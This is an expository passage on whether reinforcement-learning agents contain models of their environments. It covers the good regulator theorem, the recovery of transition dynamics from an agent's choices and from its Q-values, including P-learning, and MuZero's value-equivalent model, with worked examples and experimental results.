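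However, the rule may assign the same action to every event. For example, a valve might have to keep the flow through a pipe constant while the pressure varies. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut holds the flow at zero, so the entropy is zero too. No regulator can be simpler or more successful, and by this definition it is a model of the pressure, although it never responds to the pressure. The example also shows a problem with using entropy to measure success, since a pipe that never delivers any water counts as a complete success.

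The paper has more than 1,700 citations, but *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people disagree about whether it proves what its title claims. Richens and colleagues raise the objection about constant actions themselves, and they don't regard a definite rule for choosing actions as real evidence of a model. Their own theorem avoids the problem because the probabilities recovered from the agent's choices must match the true transition probabilities. An agent that always made the same opening move would lose many of the bets.

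Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In their version of the theorem, the model is an interpretation that an observer can give of a successful agent, and it may be trivial. This version applies to many more agents than the theorem about goals, but it implies much less about each of them.

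### Which environment the agent has modelled

The recovered model describes the environment where the agent has a low failure rate. If researchers have measured the agent's performance only in a simulator, the theorem guarantees a model of the simulator.

In the slippery maze, a robot trained in a simulator where moves never slip still takes the best routes on the real floor, so ordinary navigation doesn't reveal its mistake. But if it can bet on either ten successes in ten attempts or at most nine, it will bet on ten. On the real floor, that bet wins with a probability of 0.107, while the other wins with a probability of 0.893. The robot's failure rate on this goal is 0.88. Goals like this can distinguish an agent that has modelled the real floor from one that has modelled only its simulator, even when both take the same routes.

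Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that applies even if the agent fails in the real environment, as long as it chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same questions then recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. For the robot trained in the simulator, the recovered probability would be 1. A researcher could compare this with the measured rate of 0.8 and find the error before it caused an accident.

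An agent needs even more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. If a pump and a warning light in a factory always come on together, a transition function can record this without recording which one switches on the other. Until an engineer disconnected one of them, an agent could achieve any goal in that factory without knowing which. An accurate transition function for a simulator may therefore not be enough for an agent that has to work somewhere else.

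### Where the theorem stops

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. To get evidence that a network uses its plans, researchers have to edit its activity, as they did with the Sokoban player. The theorem can also fail to detect knowledge an agent has. An agent with an excellent model and a poor planner may fail at so many goals that its choices reveal little, although a probe might still find the model.

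One practical obstacle is that the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, whose performance generally can't be calculated without the transition function that the researcher is trying to recover. In the experiment, the researchers already had that function. Another obstacle is that the number of questions grows quickly with the size of the environment. The test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, while StreetLearn's smallest region has about 61 billion. Most of those are impossible, but ruling them out beforehand requires knowing part of the map. Richens and colleagues hope that better algorithms will eventually extract models from capable agents, so that people can check an agent's plans in environments they don't understand well themselves.

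Most of the trained agents in the earlier cases don't meet the theorem's conditions. StreetLearn's courier comes closest, since it receives a destination as an input, but each destination is a goal of depth 1. With no time limit, an agent could achieve any such goal by wandering until it arrived, without knowing anything about the streets. The courier had a reason to learn the streets because it earned more reward by delivering quickly, but the theorem doesn't take speed into account. Sokoban and Crafter break the rule that every state must be reachable from every other, because a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban stays there and the agent in Crafter can't come back from the lava.

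The agents in CoinRun and Crafter also learned from a single reward function and can't receive any other goal. The method can't be applied to them because nobody can offer them a choice of bets. They may still know something about how their environments behave, but a policy for one task may require very little knowledge of the transition function, and the theorem gives no minimum for it. For such agents, Q-values are a more promising source of information about the environment, because they assign a number to every action, including the ones the agent doesn't choose.

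## Recovering the environment from an agent's value estimates

A Q-value depends on where an action leads, but only through the value of that state. In the maze from the first section, an agent on the square below the goal can move left or down. Either move takes it to a square two moves from the goal, so both have a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Swapping the effects of those two moves on that square would leave every Q-value the same.

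This is value equivalence, and with a single goal it affects most of the maze. Apart from the goal and the square below it, the squares come in pairs that lie equally far from the goal. A researcher who had all the Q-values and knew that moves never slip could work out where four of the 36 moves lead, but the other 32 would each have two possible destinations.

### A model that only has to get the values right

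Designers can also use value equivalence to simplify an agent's model. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued that a model-based agent should use its limited capacity for what matters in planning. They call two models equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if applying Bellman's relation once gives the same numbers in both. A model can then leave out anything that doesn't affect those numbers. Adding policies or functions to the set rules out more models. When the policies cover every action in every state and there are as many independent value functions as states, only the true model remains.

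DeepMind's game-playing agent MuZero plans with a model of this sort. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three parts. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a reward. The third estimates a hidden state's value and suggests a policy for it. To choose a move, MuZero searches through many simulated sequences of actions without trying them in the real game.

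In training, the model starts from a recorded position and follows the next five actions that the agent really took. Training reduces the sum

total error = the sum over these steps of (error in reward + error in value + error in policy)

along with a small penalty on large network weights. The correct reward is the one the agent received, and the correct policy is the one its search recommended. The correct value is the final result in a board game, or in other games the next few rewards plus the search's own estimate of the rest. Nothing in the sum requires a hidden state to match the board, or even to contain enough information to redraw it.

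MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, which planned with the actual rules. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, even when the search took 100 times as long as in training. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly.

### How well MuZero's model judges unfamiliar play

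He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model gives correct values for any way of playing, as such results might suggest. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, they trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three games with no randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. They then took states from the agents' play and compared the total reward that a sequence of actions actually brought with the model's prediction.

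The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead, but the errors grew with sequence length, even for the agent's own policy. They were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate value estimates for the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't assign it a higher value.

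To see how much this matters, He and colleagues removed the learned policy's guidance from the search, so that it treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned value estimates with estimates from random play inside the model. This unguided search worked somewhat in the pole game, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. With the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but not in Breakout. The guidance seems to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

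MuZero's success in Go doesn't contradict this. The policy also guided its search there, so the result doesn't show that the model could judge moves MuZero would never consider. However, the 2023 tests used three games much simpler than Go, and the agents' experience may not have been varied enough. The training objective can also lead a model to the wrong values, even when the model only has to get the values right. According to *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), when a model's predictions are random, objectives like MuZero's favour models whose predictions vary too little, even if these models give the wrong values.

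### One equation for each goal

MuZero's designers gave it a model and accepted that the model might not resemble the game. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, started with model-free agents and asked when their Q-values leave only one possible transition function. For each goal g, the Q-value of taking action a in state s is an average over the possible next states s′:

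Q_g(s, a) = the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × M_g(s′)

where M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability and M_g(s′) is the value of arriving in s′ for goal g, which is the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of what follows. If reaching the goal ends the episode, that discounted value is zero at the goal. An agent's designer usually knows P, or samples from it, and wants Q, whereas a researcher with a trained agent already has Q. If the researcher also has the policy and the reward function, they can compute M from all three, leaving the transition probabilities as the only unknowns.

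One goal gives one equation for each state and action, usually with many unknown probabilities. A second goal adds another equation with the same unknowns, because changing the goal doesn't change where actions lead. Stacking the equations gives a linear system, M × P = Q, in which M has a row for each goal and a column for each state.

In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) had already proposed rearranging Bellman's relation in this way for a single goal. Letcher and colleagues point out that the method works only in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. It also assumes, roughly, that states far apart have clearly different values, and the paired squares in the maze don't meet this assumption.

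### Three rooms and an unreliable cart

Suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C. Walking always takes it one room along. In room A it can also board a cart, which stays in A with probability 0.6, goes to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.5.

If the goal is room C, arriving in C is worth 1. Arriving in B is worth 0.5, because the robot still has to walk one room, and arriving in A is worth 0.25. The cart's Q-value is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. Walking from A has a Q-value of 0.5, so a well-trained robot never takes the cart, but it still has a Q-value for taking the cart.

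A researcher who knows only this Q-value can't recover the cart's probabilities. The true ones, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, fit, but so do 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and so do 0.8, 0 and 0.2. Making room B a second goal adds a row:

| Equation | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in room C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Goal in room B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities add up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

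Rooms A and C both have weight 0.5 in the second row, so that row's total exceeds 0.5 by half of B's probability. The excess is 0.15, so B's probability is 0.3. The first row then gives 0.6 for A and 0.1 for C, the only values that fit. The second goal alone would not have been enough, because A and C are equally far from B.

The answer is exact only if the Q-values are. If the cart's Q-value for goal B were too high by 0.01, the estimate for B would be 0.32 instead of 0.3. This error grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because the researcher divides by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the weights in the second row would be 0.99, 1 and 0.99, and the same mistake would shift the estimate by 1.

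### How many goals are enough

The maze is easier than the cart because its moves never slip. Each Q-value equals the worth of arriving in one particular square, so the researcher only has to find the square that matches. This works if no two squares have the same worth for every goal. Adding a goal in the bottom left corner achieves this. For example, the two squares that are two moves from the first goal are three and five moves from the second. The two distances together identify every square, so the researcher can recover all the moves.

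Letcher and colleagues proved how many goals are enough for almost every choice of reward function:

| Environment | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible results, known beforehand | N − 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible results, not known beforehand | 2N − 1 |
| Random, with no further restriction | As many as there are states |

The cart fits the second row of the table. It has three possible destinations, but two goals are enough because the probabilities must add up to 1, which removes the need for a third goal.

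"Almost every" here means that if a designer drew the reward for each state at random from a continuous range, the chance of an ambiguous result would be zero. Designers seldom choose rewards that way. The usual reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, gives an ambiguous result in a deterministic environment, which is why a single goal isn't enough in the maze. Adding a small random amount to the reward in every state removes the ambiguity. In a random environment, the usual rewards work if every state serves as a goal, except for rare combinations of environment, policy and discount factor. In one three-state example, recovery fails only when the discount factor is exactly 1/√2, or about 0.707.

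These results hold for any policy, good or bad, as long as the Q-values are correct for it. But the theorem on recovering the environment from an agent's choices requires the agent to be competent at long sequences of goals.

Errors in the Q-values have different effects in the two kinds of environment. In a deterministic one, the match stays correct until the errors become large enough to confuse two states. The guarantee holds if

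total error over all the goals < D / (2(1 + γm))

where m is the number of actions and D is the smallest difference between two states' columns in M. For the maze with two goals, D is about 0.139 and the limit is about 0.015. In a random environment there is no such safe margin. The error in the recovered probabilities can grow in proportion to the error in the Q-values, as it did for the cart.

Adding discount factors or policies generally can't substitute for adding goals. Suppose a lottery sends the agent permanently to one of three rooms, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. An even chance of the first or third room has the same value as a certain place in the second, whatever the discount factor or policy. Q-values for this reward function therefore can't distinguish the two lotteries, but Q-values for a second goal that rewarded only the middle room could.

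When positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and the usual goals must cover the whole range of states to guarantee that the environment can be recovered. For some smooth rewards in deterministic environments, a finite number of goals is enough. Letcher and colleagues have no proof for continuous, random environments where the agent's policy changes with the goal, though they expect one exists.

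### P-learning

In a large environment the researcher can't write out the system of equations. Letcher and colleagues therefore developed P-learning, which reverses the roles in Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they fit the environment, and P-learning adjusts a model of the environment until it fits the Q-values. The general version works like this:

1. Start with a network that gives a probability for every next state. Its first guesses can be arbitrary.
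2. Pick a goal, a state and an action.
3. Draw two possible next states from the model, and let the agent's policy choose an action in each.
4. For each draw, calculate the mismatch, which is the reward in the next state, plus γ times the Q-value of the action chosen there, minus the Q-value of the original action.
5. Multiply the two mismatches. If the product is positive, make the second draw less likely in the model. If it is negative, make it more likely.
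6. Repeat with another goal, state and action.

The first draw gives an estimate of whether the values of the model's predicted states are too high or too low on average. The second draw is the state whose probability changes. If both draws have values that are too high, the model should predict the second state less often. If the first value is too high but the second is too low, predicting the second state more often lowers the average. The procedure needs no further experience of the environment, because both draws come from the model.

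In a deterministic environment, the network can predict a single next state. Training then adjusts the prediction until its value matches the Q-value, and each comparison needs only one sample.

For a small table of probabilities, each update is

new P = old P − α × Mᵀ × (M × old P − Q)

where α is a small step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Letcher and colleagues proved that this converges to the solution closest to the first guess. If M allows only one solution, the first guess doesn't matter. Otherwise the result reflects the researcher's starting point as well as the agent's knowledge.

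In the cart example, P-learning can settle on numbers that aren't valid probabilities. Starting from one third for each room, with two goals and no rule that the probabilities add up to 1, the updates settle at about 0.37, 0.41 and 0.10. These numbers satisfy both goals' equations but add up to only 0.89. Restoring valid probabilities after each step prevents this, as does using a network whose outputs always add up to 1.

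### Three versions of FourRooms

The first experiments used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares in four rooms connected by narrow passages. Letcher and colleagues used a form of Q-learning to train agents on different numbers of goals, then recovered a model of the environment from each agent. They used each model to plan routes to two new goals. The new tasks also included unsafe squares that ended the episode without reward. The agents had never had to avoid such squares before.

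| Version | How moves work | Training goals | Result of planning in the recovered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always succeed unless a wall is in the way | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Go as chosen half the time, otherwise turn 90 degrees left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

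The first two results required more information than the number of goals suggests. In the deterministic version, the researchers subtracted a different random number between 0 and 1 from the reward in each square. This single goal therefore gave nearly every square a distinct reward, and the researchers knew these rewards when they recovered the model. In the windy version, they told the recovery program that each move ends on the current square or one of its four neighbours. This reduced the number of unknown probabilities from 68 to five, and the theorem requires four goals to recover five probabilities.

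The teleporting result goes further beyond the theory, which guarantees success only with 68 goals. Most moves in this version are still deterministic, and a few goals can be enough to identify their results. The test may also be easy to pass, since a plan can be nearly optimal even if some teleporting probabilities are wrong. For these small grids, the researchers solved the equations directly instead of using the step-by-step procedure.

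### Position goals and velocity goals

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of the joints' angles and speeds, which determine the fingertip's position. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each a fingertip position, with a reward of 1 for coming within 0.2 units of the goal. Four goals fall far short of covering the continuous range of states, so the theory's guarantees did not apply.

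P-learning nevertheless recovered an accurate model in less than 10 seconds. The researchers then used the model to plan for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The resulting policies were close to optimal in the simulator on all three. No training reward depended on speed, but learning about speed was still useful to the agents, because how soon the fingertip reaches a position depends on how fast the joints are already turning.

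The agents' Q-values were much less accurate than the model. On a scale that adjusts for how much each quantity varies, the error was 0.57 for the Q-values and 0.00012 for the model. This is surprising, given how much a small error distorted the cart's probabilities. A likely explanation is that P-learning depends on how consistent the Q-values of successive states are with each other. Suppose all the Q-values for a goal are too high by 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value of the next state is then too high by 0.099, so nearly all of the error cancels. Q-learning trains the agent to make successive values consistent in this way, and they can be consistent while still being wrong.

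The second environment was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One agent was trained with four positions as goals and another with four speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model. They also propose, as an informal hypothesis, that a few goals about some variables may be enough to teach an agent how all the connected variables behave.

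The similarity may come partly from the method, because both models started as networks that predicted almost no change from the present state and went through the same fitting procedure. The error of the model from the position-trained agent, 0.0067, is also hard to interpret. Positions in MountainCar span 1.8 units, and the car moves at most 0.07 in a step. If the error is relative to the spread of positions, a model in which the car never moved would score about 0.006. The planning tests are better evidence, because planning a route would be impossible in a model where the car never moved. In MountainCar, these tests included reaching the top of the hill without exceeding a speed limit.

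### Better agents and better models

Letcher and colleagues also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, from one to six layers of 32 to 2,048 units each, training each size ten times. Agents that earned more return on the four training goals contained more accurate models. The rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Return on the training goals also had a correlation of 0.95 with how well policies planned in the recovered model did on new goals.

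These figures are strong evidence for agents of this kind in this task. But the agents differed only in network size, and a larger network could improve both the Q-values and the model. The correlation doesn't show that higher-scoring agents have better models when their rewards or experience differ. An agent with a single goal in the maze can score perfectly while its Q-values leave most moves ambiguous.

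### What the recovery requires

To recover the environment, a researcher needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function for every goal. Many agents have no Q-values. The Crafter agent's critic, for example, estimates only state values. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which excludes the blind navigation agents and StreetLearn's courier. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested P-learning on very large environments with discrete states, and they don't offer it as a replacement for model-based training.

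As with recovery from an agent's choices, finding a model doesn't show that the agent uses it. The Reacher agent couldn't have pursued a target speed by itself, since it had no way to receive such a goal. A separate program had to extract the model and plan with it. The Q-values contained the necessary information, but the agent only compared them to choose actions.

The recovered dynamics are also, at best, those of the training environment. All the plans in these experiments ran in the same simulators the agents trained in. If an agent learned accurate Q-values in Gigaflow, a model recovered from them would include that simulator's unusually short red lights. Adding goals wouldn't correct this, because the agent would learn the Q-values for those goals in the same simulator.
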